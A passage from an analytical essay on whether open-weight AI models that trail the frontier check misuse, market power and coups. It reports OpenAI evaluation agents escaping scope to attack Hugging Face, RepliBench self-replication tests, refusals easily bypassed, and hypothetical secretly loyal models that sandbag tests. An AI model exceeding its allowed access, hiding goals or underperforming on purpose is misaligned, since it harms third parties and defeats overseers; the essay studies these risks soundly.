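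None of these announcements was about open models. Anthropic obtained its lattice results with unreleased versions of Claude, and nobody has shown that an open model could find the undisclosed weaknesses. The announcements matter here because of how long it takes to respond. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order of June 2026 gave the most important systems until 2030 to replace the methods they use for keys and until 2031 to replace those for digital signatures. Government agencies have until 2035 to complete the whole transition.

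The officials behind the 2 December statement expect such AI capabilities to be widely used, including by cybercriminals, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for advanced AI.) If an open model could make comparable discoveries a year from now, the most important systems might still be two or three years from completing the change, and others seven or eight. If somebody leaked the methods before then, attackers might not need a model.

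Even finishing the migration would not protect messages that somebody has already copied. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA warns adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt when they can. Soghoian also fears that a rushed upgrade will cost more than a planned one and take down important systems.

In biology, defence may take years after the danger becomes clear. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which is faster than "multi-year" suggests. But producing and distributing enough doses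 took much longer.

Even eleven months is nearly three times a four-month lag, so Amodei could be far too pessimistic and still be right that the lag is too short. A short lag would matter less if governments prepared before a dangerous model existed, for instance by stockpiling masks and improving ventilation, which help against many different agents. Amodei presents the imbalance between attack and defence as a worry that needs rigorous testing. The trial by Hong and colleagues is one of the few direct tests so far, and it used models that are now well behind the frontier.

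### Who depends on a public release

Delaying the release of weights restrains opportunists most. A fraudster or lone extremist usually has to use whatever is publicly available, while an intelligence service can train its own model, steal one, or use a closed one through false accounts. In the same statement for Anthropic, Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Publishing a weaker model would add little to what such a government could do.

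The distinction also affects which restrictions make sense. Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would mostly inconvenience law-abiding companies, while opportunists could still download the weights.

Opportunists also have to run the models they download. Someone with only a home computer can run only smaller models, and so faces a longer delay than the headline lag.

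Renting access removes much of that obstacle. AISI estimated that one run of its long network test with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at the developer's advertised price. A company that hosts an open model for customers can still log requests and close accounts, much as a closed provider can. Someone who rents machines and installs the model there avoids those controls, but this requires more money and technical skill, which a ransomware gang may well have and a casual attacker probably won't.

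Criminal groups with moderate resources probably gain the most from unmonitored access to the strongest open models. They can afford to rent a large server but could not train a frontier model. More people can benefit as smaller models improve, so a release can become more dangerous to the public months later, when someone distils it into a version that runs on cheaper hardware.

### Models that nobody can switch off

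Once a developer has published a model's weights, training the model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few safeguards left, and users can often reverse it easily. Refusals also barely obstructed AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task but complied after a few repeated attempts. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without resisting.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, however far it trails the frontier. But a longer lag makes this loss of control matter less, because a weaker model can do less damage if it acts against its user's wishes or if its user wants to cause harm.

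Closed systems can also get out of control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The response was slow, but the company had the power to act. The person running a downloaded model may be the only one who can shut it down, and may not want to.

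A release would be more worrying if the model could copy itself to new machines. In April 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published *RepliBench*, which tests whether a model can obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights, install them elsewhere and keep the copies running. Given ten attempts per task, the best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. Models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably, and the researchers concluded that none of them yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

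These results are old, and open models have since passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on general tests. Unlike the models in *RepliBench*, an open model does not need to steal its weights from a company, because it can download them if it has internet access. But running a leading open model takes expensive machines and a lot of electricity, so a copy would be easier to find than an ordinary computer virus, which can hide on a laptop. That protection will weaken as smaller models become more capable.

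The capability gap matters more for a model spreading copies of itself across the internet than for a person planning a biological attack. Defenders with a much stronger closed system might be able to use it to find runaway copies and repair the weaknesses those copies exploit. The trailing model would then be a nuisance, though perhaps a very damaging one. If the open model were nearly as good as their closed system, defenders could not count on this advantage.

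### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander cites this advantage in arguing for leaving open weights alone for now. In his August 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he describes himself as neutral about open-weight AI, although he doubts that it can last. He argues that if companies manage to make closed models safe, their lead of about six months will give people time to prepare for dangerous open models with the closed models' help, and that defenders will still have the stronger systems after the open models arrive.

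The closed models' lead would not help much if those models were themselves unsafe, and Alexander says that nobody knows how to align AI. He therefore thinks people need to act in advance to prevent an AI takeover, whether or not open models exist. A system planning a takeover would try to hide its intentions until it was ready, so people could not rely on a warning.

He treats criminal misuse differently. He argues that people resist paying to prevent a disaster but support drastic measures after the first one, so campaigners should press for restrictions in advance only when waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. In his view, hacking doesn't meet that condition because, although it might cost billions of dollars, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

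Astral Codex Ten extends the argument to biological attacks, with less confidence. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent. The median death toll in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. Alexander expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack that killed two people would then be enough to make governments restrict the technology.

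He thinks the strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one after AI doubles an attacker's effectiveness but before it multiplies it a thousandfold. Then there would be no small disaster to serve as a warning.

Faster progress leaves less time for an attempt, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose extremists make one serious attempt every two years on average, at random times. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubles every four months, this takes three years, and the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. If it doubles every month, this takes nine months, and the chance falls to 31%.

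Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. He also expects hacking to alarm governments even if no biological attack happens first. Both claims seem plausible, but a government responding to hacking might restrict models that are good at hacking and overlook those that are good at biology.

Another reason to doubt that a small disaster would come first is that a complicated attack fails if any essential step fails. An attack with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90%, the attack works about 59% of the time. The whole attack becomes about nineteen times as likely to succeed even though the chance at each step less than doubles. An observer watching only for successful attacks could therefore see almost none until AI had become very helpful to attackers.

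The greatest weakness of waiting is that new restrictions cannot recall models already released. After a first disaster, a government might stop the next release, but people would keep the model that helped cause the disaster and any better ones published during the investigation. The United States could not act alone either, because the developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei argues that even mandatory testing would need China's cooperation to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited measures against biological weapons because it is also at risk.

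One could also object that the dangerous models have already been released. GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of the best closed models from four months earlier, at a lower price and with safeguards that barely hindered AISI. Small models that make sexual images of real people have done harm for years. For these harms, the policy of waiting now means deciding how much harm is enough to justify restrictions, rather than waiting for a first case.

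Alexander's approach is more convincing for hacking than for biology. People usually notice large cyberattacks eventually and can repair many of the weaknesses, though at considerable cost. A biological attack may kill a great many people before there is any useful warning, and a vaccine would probably take far longer than the four to six months that closed models stay ahead of open ones.

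## Whether trailing models restrain leading companies in the market

Step 1 of the objection holds that a released model restrains a leader only as far as it can replace the leader's own model. The market is the easiest place to test this claim, because companies that buy AI have to judge how well one model can replace another and spend money based on that judgment.

### What a free alternative does to a price

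Only a closed model's developer and its chosen partners can sell access to it. Anyone with enough computing power can sell access to an open model, without having to recover the cost of training it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted sixteen companies selling access to DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, a website where developers can use hundreds of models from different suppliers. Only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5 there. Claude Sonnet 4 had five suppliers, but they all charged the same price, presumably because Anthropic had set it.

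Companies hosting the same open model compete on price, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it. The price may not fall that far, because *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large price differences between hosts of the same open model. Even so, open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores.

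Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer when the frontier model does it, and $90 when an open model does it at a cost of $10. The open model leaves the customer $80 better off. The closed developer has to leave the customer at least as well off, so it can charge at most $20. If the open model's work is worth only $40, the customer gains just $30 from using it, and the closed developer can charge up to $70. In general,

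highest price = *F* − *O* + *c*

where *F* is the value of the frontier model's work, *O* is the value of the open model's work and *c* is the cost of running the open model. If the customer had no alternative at all, the developer could charge the full $100.

A long lag weakens this check only on some tasks. Once an open model can read an invoice correctly, a better model adds no value, so the ceiling on that work stays the same however much frontier models improve. In drug design, better work is worth more. If the frontier model's work becomes worth $130 while the open model's stays at $90, the ceiling rises from $20 to $50. When customers compete against each other, as in share trading or a lawsuit, the open model's work may even lose value because the other side has a better model. Step 1 is therefore about right for trading and lawsuits but wrong for invoices.

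*Open weights are quietly closing up*, an essay on the economics of open models, borrows from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a monopolist behaves competitively if its customers could leave for a cheap and credible alternative. The essay concedes that the fit is imperfect. Strictly, the theory assumes that a new competitor has almost no costs it cannot recover, while training a frontier model is very expensive. Open weights remove most of that obstacle for hosting, since a company can rent machines, offer somebody else's model and stop without losing much. They help far less when a company wants to build the next frontier model.

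The essay also compares open models to generic drugs, which push drug companies to cut the price of old treatments and make their money on new ones. But some drug companies instead keep a brand's price high and sell to the patients and doctors who never switch. AI developers could do the same if their customers are reluctant to leave.

### How much work needs the frontier

Most paid work goes to models well short of the best. Demirer and colleagues matched usage on OpenRouter with scores on Artificial Analysis's index, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They measured usage in tokens, the fragments of text by which companies price AI. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but half of all usage went to models scoring 0.44 or less, and nine-tenths to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Models used for programming had the highest average score, 0.51, while those used for translation averaged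 0.32. On Microsoft's Azure service, whose customers are probably larger and more established, usage also fell well short of the frontier.

These figures leave a lot of room for trailing models, but customers' standards are rising. In January 2025 the median was 0.30. Customers who had managed with a 0.30 model moved to a much better one within a year, perhaps because it cost about the same. An open model that stopped improving would gradually lose these customers, even if it could still do everything they once used it for.

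Open models improved quickly in 2026 and took a much larger share of the work on OpenRouter. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models in August were open. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post, includes an undated snapshot in which open models account for 69.1% of tokens among the models it classifies. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* attributes the shift to developers moving easier tasks from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones. This fits the prediction from the price example that customers keep paying for the frontier model only where it is worth the extra price.

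OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, because the site is designed for switching between models. But plenty of open-model use happens elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, nearly five times OpenRouter's traffic based on Sacra's figure of about 250 trillion a month.

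### A third of the work for 4% of the money

In July 2026 Mozilla announced that open models handled about a third of "real-world AI usage" but earned just 4% of the revenue. The two figures seem to come from different studies of OpenRouter.

Nagle and Yue estimated that open models had 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue from May to September 2025. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* credits a Mozilla report with similar figures, 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. According to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla cited Nagle and Yue and also drew on OpenRouter's dataset of 100 trillion tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the OpenRouter dataset and found that open models had reached about a third of tokens by late 2025. The 4% revenue share belongs with the 20% usage share rather than with this later figure, because Nagle and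 Yue's estimates of revenue and usage cover the same months.

The figures also seem inconsistent. Nagle and Yue found that open models cost about a sixth as much per token as closed ones, so a third of the tokens would bring in about 8% of the revenue, not 4%.

"Real-world AI usage" is too broad a description of OpenRouter's data, since Nagle and Yue estimate that the service handles about 1% or less of the market for access to language models. Researchers also disagree about open models' share of usage on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues find that open models rose to 45% of tokens in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December, while Nagle and Yue never put them above 30% in the summer.

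Open models can restrain the leaders even with a low share of revenue. If open models did all of the world's invoice reading at cost, they would earn very little from it. If a closed developer kept the work by charging $20 instead of the $100 it would have charged without an open competitor, the open model would earn nothing, although it had saved the customer $80. Open models might have 4% of revenue because they hold prices down or because customers have little interest in them.

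### Savings that customers leave unclaimed

Nagle and Yue's main result concerns customers who used closed models when they could apparently have had a better open model for less money. For each closed model in each week of the summer of 2025, they looked for an open model with a higher benchmark score and a lower price. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions and on coding, and its price was $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

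They then calculated that if every customer in this position switched, OpenRouter's revenue would fall by a median of 70.6%, with a range of 57% to 80% depending on the benchmark and how they chose the replacement. The median implies $24.8 billion in unclaimed savings when applied to a market they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025.

That total is quite uncertain. It assumes that customers across the whole market behave like those on OpenRouter, and it relies on benchmarks with public questions, where open models tend to look better than they do on private tests. Some customers who seemed to be wasting money may have known that the closed model did their work better. Nagle and Yue accept that customers may care about things the study could not measure, such as brand, trust or where a model comes from. They also note that customers could make some of the savings by switching to a cheaper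 closed model.

The reverse calculation gives a much smaller number. If open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending would rise by only 1% to 3.5%, or between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. Small closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite were already cheap, which would have given many users of open models an affordable alternative.

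This smaller estimate assumes that closed developers would keep charging the same prices if their open competitors disappeared, so it leaves out the disputed question of whether open models keep those prices down. Still, it is fair to ask how much restraint a release adds beyond existing competition among closed developers. By analogy with marginal risk, this added restraint is the marginal check. If Google would have sold a cheap model anyway, an equally good open one changes the price less than the ceiling formula suggests.

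### The power to leave

Customers may also stay because switching is expensive. They have to rewrite software, test the new model on their own work and get legal approval. In the price example, if switching costs the customer the equivalent of $15 per task, the closed developer can charge $35 instead of $20.

Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Most of those that used several sent over 90% of their work to one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) similarly reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month it covers.

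A firm that uses one model isn't necessarily locked in, since it might be able to replace that model within a week. Customers often change models. None of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in December 2025 existed that February. But customers seem less willing to change suppliers. Newer versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly replaced older versions of Sonnet, and MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that a new model seldom draws its users from a rival developer.

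Most of what keeps people from using open models would remain even if those models got closer to the frontier. SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026. Among those adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of the open models' users ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. In Mozilla's list of the difficulties developers named, the cost of computing came first at 27%, followed by security, privacy and compliance at 26%. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Paying another company to host the model solves some of these problems, though a hospital with strict rules about patient data may then have to vet the host.

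A customer's threat to leave can concern more than price. A closed developer can change what it does with customers' data, forbid certain uses or retire a model that a customer has built a product on. A customer with a copy of an open model can keep running it for years. Even a trailing model offers this protection if it is good enough for the customer's task. In Mozilla's survey, 31% of buyers gave priority to licensing terms and 26% to ownership, which suggests that a fair number of them value this protection.

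Open models also come with licence terms. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Few customers will ever be large enough for this to matter. A greater risk is that developers stop publishing new weights. Customers would keep the models they had, which would still limit what leading companies could charge for work those models could do, but not for newer kinds of work.

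### Prices since DeepSeek R1

If open releases force closed developers to cut their prices, the cuts should appear in price lists. Demirer and colleagues have daily prices from November 2024 to December 2025, which includes the release of DeepSeek R1. Most closed models kept their launch price throughout, and new versions tended to cost about as much as the ones they replaced. Anthropic, for example, charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Weighted by usage, 0.9% of closed models' prices changed in a typical week, compared with 10.5% of open models' prices.

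While list prices stayed steady, customers got much better models for the same money and could buy a fixed level of ability for far less. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the cheapest model at GPT-4's level cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Mozilla, which measures this differently, found that the price fell roughly sixtyfold over 45 months.

UC Today reports that Mozilla attributes most of the fall in prices to open releases. Open models surely contributed, since so many companies compete to host them. But chips and software also improved, and closed developers competed with each other. xAI's closed Grok Code Fast 1 took market share from Google and Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, and Demirer and colleagues think it also helps explain why open models lost ground. To isolate the effect of open releases, a researcher would need to compare prices for work that a new open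 model could do with prices for work it could not.

The evidence after Kimi K3 is thinner. According to Mozilla, the model came within two index points of Claude Fable 5 at about 30% of the price. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues noted that companies were handing out "usage resets", which give subscribers more use for the same fee, and saw this as a sign of stronger competition. Open models may have contributed to it, but OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other.

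Open models can become more expensive too. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla records. Other hosts can undercut DeepSeek on any model whose weights it has published, but if the increase reflects a shortage of computing power, those hosts' costs will rise too. In the price example, if the open model cost $30 to run instead of $10, the closed developer could charge $40 instead of $20.

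### Why the leaders grew anyway

The best evidence against the market check is how much money the leading companies make. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. Nagle and Yue estimated the entire 2025 market at $35.1 billion. Their figure excludes chatbot subscriptions, which Anthropic also sells, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much revenue grew while customers had cheap open models available.

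Revenue can grow quickly even when something restrains prices, if customers buy much more. But price cuts alone would not explain growth on this scale. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a supplier cuts a model's price by 10%, usage rises by slightly more than 10% in the short run, so revenue barely changes. Most of the growth must have come from better models and new uses for them.

Coding was probably the most important of those uses. Cloutier and colleagues claim, with some exaggeration, that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which arrived in the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money. If so, for well over a year open models did little to limit what Anthropic could charge for its most valuable work, and the objection was right about that work during that period. Revenue figures from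 August came too early to show whether the check returns once open models catch up. Profit margins on coding over the following year would be better evidence.

### Few builders, many sellers

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration judged in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* (2024) that open-weight models were unlikely to have much effect on the industry that builds advanced models, because development takes so much computing power and other resources. The agency thought competition was more likely to increase among the applications built on advanced models. The International AI Safety Report (2025) also expected more competition in applications than in model development.

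Access to another company's weights has not enabled a newcomer to overtake the companies that build the best models. Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter in both April and December 2025. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis's index.

The next four places on the index all went to open models, which fits the NTIA's forecast less well. Computing power mattered as much as the NTIA said for training these models, but publishing the weights let their developers reach customers without building enough data centres to serve them all. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because new companies were offering open models. Aubakirova and colleagues report that the Chinese developer MiniMax went from no traffic to a substantial amount in a single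 quarter. Open weights have created real competition just below the frontier, where most of the work is.

The evidence on applications is less direct. The NTIA worried that a leading developer might cut off a start-up that threatened its products, and this risk has grown as developers sell applications such as ChatGPT and Claude Code alongside their models. A start-up that is cut off can fall back on an open model, even if that model is a few months behind.

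The NTIA warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it is, since a few companies would still control most of the computing power and skilled workers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing and earn money from hosting other developers' open models. A start-up that leaves OpenAI for an open model on Microsoft's servers still depends on a very large company, but it can move the same model to another host if Microsoft raises its price.

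## Whether trailing models can stop a developer or faction from seizing power

A trailing open model can hold down a company's prices because customers could switch to it. A group trying to take over a country doesn't depend on keeping customers, so we can't infer much from market competition about whether open models would hinder it.

### How AI could help a small group take over

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and is far more capable than anything available when they wrote. They worry most about the heads of leading AI developers, heads of state and senior military officers. They identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader,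 hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, leak it or go on strike. If AI systems and robots did that work and obeyed one person, this restraint would disappear. Tom Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because countries gained from having an educated, free population. He expects AI to reverse that.

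Outsiders with open models could do very little against robot soldiers already in a leader's service, but they might do more beforehand. Davidson and colleagues want militaries to use AI from several independent developers, so that no single developer can subvert the whole force. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson suggests putting two companies' systems in each robot, one to control it and another that can shut it down. An open model might serve as the second system, since recognising a plainly illegal order presumably takes less ability than fighting a battle.

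But open weights could also make a loyal AI workforce easier to build. A closed developer can refuse to supply one or forbid it by contract, while a leader with a good enough open model can retrain it to obey without anyone's permission.

An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve a government department or an army while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company would be best placed to create one. If AI systems had replaced most of the company's researchers, the head could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next model. That model would build it into its successors, until secretly loyal systems were running in the armed forces.

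Outsiders need access to a model to check it for a hidden loyalty, and having a different model does not give them that access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An open model could help auditors search, but their tools might miss a loyalty hidden in a much more capable model. An institution could avoid the leader's model by using an open one, but it would then have to trust whoever trained that model, and open releases rarely include their training data.

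Open release most directly affects exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues think a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everybody had the same capabilities, because others could keep it in check. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that people trying to free a head of state from legal limits could gain a big advantage by denying their opponents similar AI. An open model at the frontier would remove the part of that advantage that comes from the model itself, but one that trails the frontier would leave the leader with an advantage the size of the capability gap.

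### Sharing access without publishing weights

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing AI capabilities widely. They acknowledge that making all of them public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but they stop short of that because some capabilities are dangerous in themselves. Their advice depends on the capability:

- Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, which should not spread widely.
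- Hacking capabilities should go first to people securing critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military, and to others later.
- A developer's employees and outside auditors should have the capabilities used for AI research.
- The public should have strategic abilities, such as forecasting and political planning, wherever possible. Very powerful persuasion might be an exception.

One proposal is to give several trusted outsiders, such as auditors and safety institutes, access to capabilities that are too dangerous for the public. For strategic capabilities, it recommends that these outsiders get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives.

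The paper's discussion of sharing does not mention open weights, so none of this is a recommendation for them. A company can make a capability public through an API without releasing the weights. Davidson and colleagues do mention releasing weights in a list of routes to power that they chose not to analyse. In that route, a person could deliberately release an AI that seeks power on its own and later hands that power back to that person.

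A company can cut off API access, so outsiders who rely on it could lose their AI during a coup, when they most need it. A law or contract might protect their access if the leader could not ignore it. Nobody can withdraw a model that outsiders have already downloaded, but it will be months older than the systems trusted outsiders would have through an API.

### What outsiders could do with an older model

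Astral Codex Ten describes open weights as the only way for users to truly own an AI. Ownership could matter in a coup because plotters win by convincing soldiers that everyone else already accepts the new regime, as Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power*, a book Davidson draws on. They capture radio stations and announce victory, and the lack of opposition makes the announcement believable. A minority of the armed forces can succeed if the rest do not know how many of their colleagues object.

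Coup plotters might gain even more from controlling an AI adviser that every officer relied on than from seizing a radio station. Davidson and colleagues imagine someone who controls such a system telling all its copies to simultaneously recommend supporting the coup. A judge, officer or broadcaster with a model on their own machine could get advice from a source the plotters could not instruct. Even a model that was not the best available could explain that an order was unlawful, though plotters with a better model might still produce more convincing lies.

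Outsiders could also use open models to investigate. A newspaper or parliamentary committee could use one to go through thousands of pages of contracts and procurement records without showing an AI company what it was looking for. A model six months behind might do much of this work about as well as a new one.

An outsider's model could only read the records that investigators managed to get, so it could not expose a capability that had left no trace outside the company. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do. They also warned that a leader could instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests.

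A released model also gives rivals something to build on. Davidson and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that developers may be able to get close to the frontier with relatively little computing power, but on balance they expect fewer developers at the frontier. They cite estimates that each year the cost of developing a frontier model grows about 2.5 times, while the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls to a third. A poorer group can therefore often reproduce an ability one or two years later, but it cannot afford to stay at the frontier. A leader with strong hacking tools might also sabotage its rivals' training runs.

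### GLM-5.2 and the attack on Hugging Face

The best real-world test so far of an open model in defence came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

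Hugging Face's monitoring system, which sorts alerts with a language model the company does not name, first flagged the break-in. Staff then had to reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

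The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They estimate that this took hours instead of days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

Some reports credited GLM-5.2 with more than Hugging Face's account supports. Mint's headline, for example, was *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. Hugging Face says its teams ended the intrusion by closing the security hole, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the credentials, and it does not credit GLM-5.2 with any of these steps. However, according to Mint, Yacine Jernite, who leads the company's machine-learning work, told CNBC that it was "able to contain it very quickly using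 this model". The two accounts are compatible if staff used the model's analysis to decide which credentials to cancel and which machines to rebuild. But GLM-5.2 was reading the log of the attack, and there is no sign that it acted directly against the attacking agents.

The analysis also did not identify the attacker. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether that model was open or closed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The public learned who was responsible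 because OpenAI worked it out and admitted it, which a company trying to seize power would not have done.

Even so, the case counts against step 1 of the objection. OpenAI said that the agents ran on one of its most powerful models and a more advanced, unreleased one. On short hacking tasks, AISI had found GLM-5.2 about as good as the best closed models from four months before it. Although weaker, GLM-5.2 was still useful because the task was to read a finite log. The closed models that Hugging Face tried first were of little use because they refused the task.

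A real seizure of power would be a harder test than the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym, and that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A hostile faction would probably try to erase its traces and might do as much damage as it could. Hugging Face also had security staff and suitable machines ready, which most targets would not have.

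Hugging Face might not have needed an open model if it had arranged special access to a closed one beforehand. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI added the company to its trusted-access programme after the attack. An analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird argued that developers should control who gets which capabilities instead of simply removing safeguards. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

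Trusted access would have solved that week's problem, but OpenAI would have had to grant it to the target of its own agents' attack. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, and the company cooperated once it understood what had happened. A hostile company could refuse access or monitor the defenders' requests. Defenders could turn to another closed developer, so an open model helps most when every closed developer is unwilling to help, under pressure from the plotters, or unable to tell who is defending.

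### The same model with a thousand times the chips

Publishing a model's weights does not give anyone the compute to run them. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and the chipmaker AMD (2026) puts its weights at about 1.56 terabytes. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model page, it uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token. Most of its parameters belong to 896 specialised parts called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. This reduces computation, but different tokens need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

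AMD ran Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, each with 288 GiB of memory. The weights and the working memory for a single session of a million tokens took up about 71% of the server's total chip memory. AMD was checking that the model worked and made no claims about its speed. A university or a large newspaper could probably rent or buy such a server, but few individuals could.

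Suppose an outsider has one of these servers, a company has a thousand, and both run Kimi K3 at the same speed. If searching a program for security flaws takes one server a day, the company can search 1,000 programs in a day, while the outsider would need almost three years.

The difference is just as large when success depends on repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt to break into a system has a 0.1% chance of working. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

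1 − 0.999^*n*

The outsider would succeed about 1% of the time with ten attempts, while the company would almost certainly succeed with 10,000. More computing power can also improve a single answer. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% on a mathematics test when it had more computing power to answer with. They warn that even if a model is shared, a few people may still have exclusive capabilities if the computing power needed to get the best results from it stays concentrated.

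Extra chips help less with a task of limited size. Once Hugging Face had analysed the log, another thousand servers would have added little. Open weights also let defenders pool their efforts. A thousand organisations with one server each could search as many programs as the company if they divided the work and shared their findings. They would have to trust one another and agree on a plan, though, whereas the company can do this with a single order.

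The difference may also be more than a thousandfold. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030. Much of the computing power that outsiders could rent belongs to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a faction that controlled the government might order those companies to cut off its opponents. Outsiders with their own servers would be less vulnerable to such an order, though they would still need electricity.

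David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader version of this criticism in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that openness can make AI more transparent and let people reuse and extend it. But developing and running AI on a large scale also takes data, labour, software and computing power, much of which a few large companies control. These companies can benefit from openness too. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, both free software for building AI models, and the two companies can easily adopt what other people make with these tools. Widder and colleagues conclude that openness alone will not spread power. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has raised a similar doubt.

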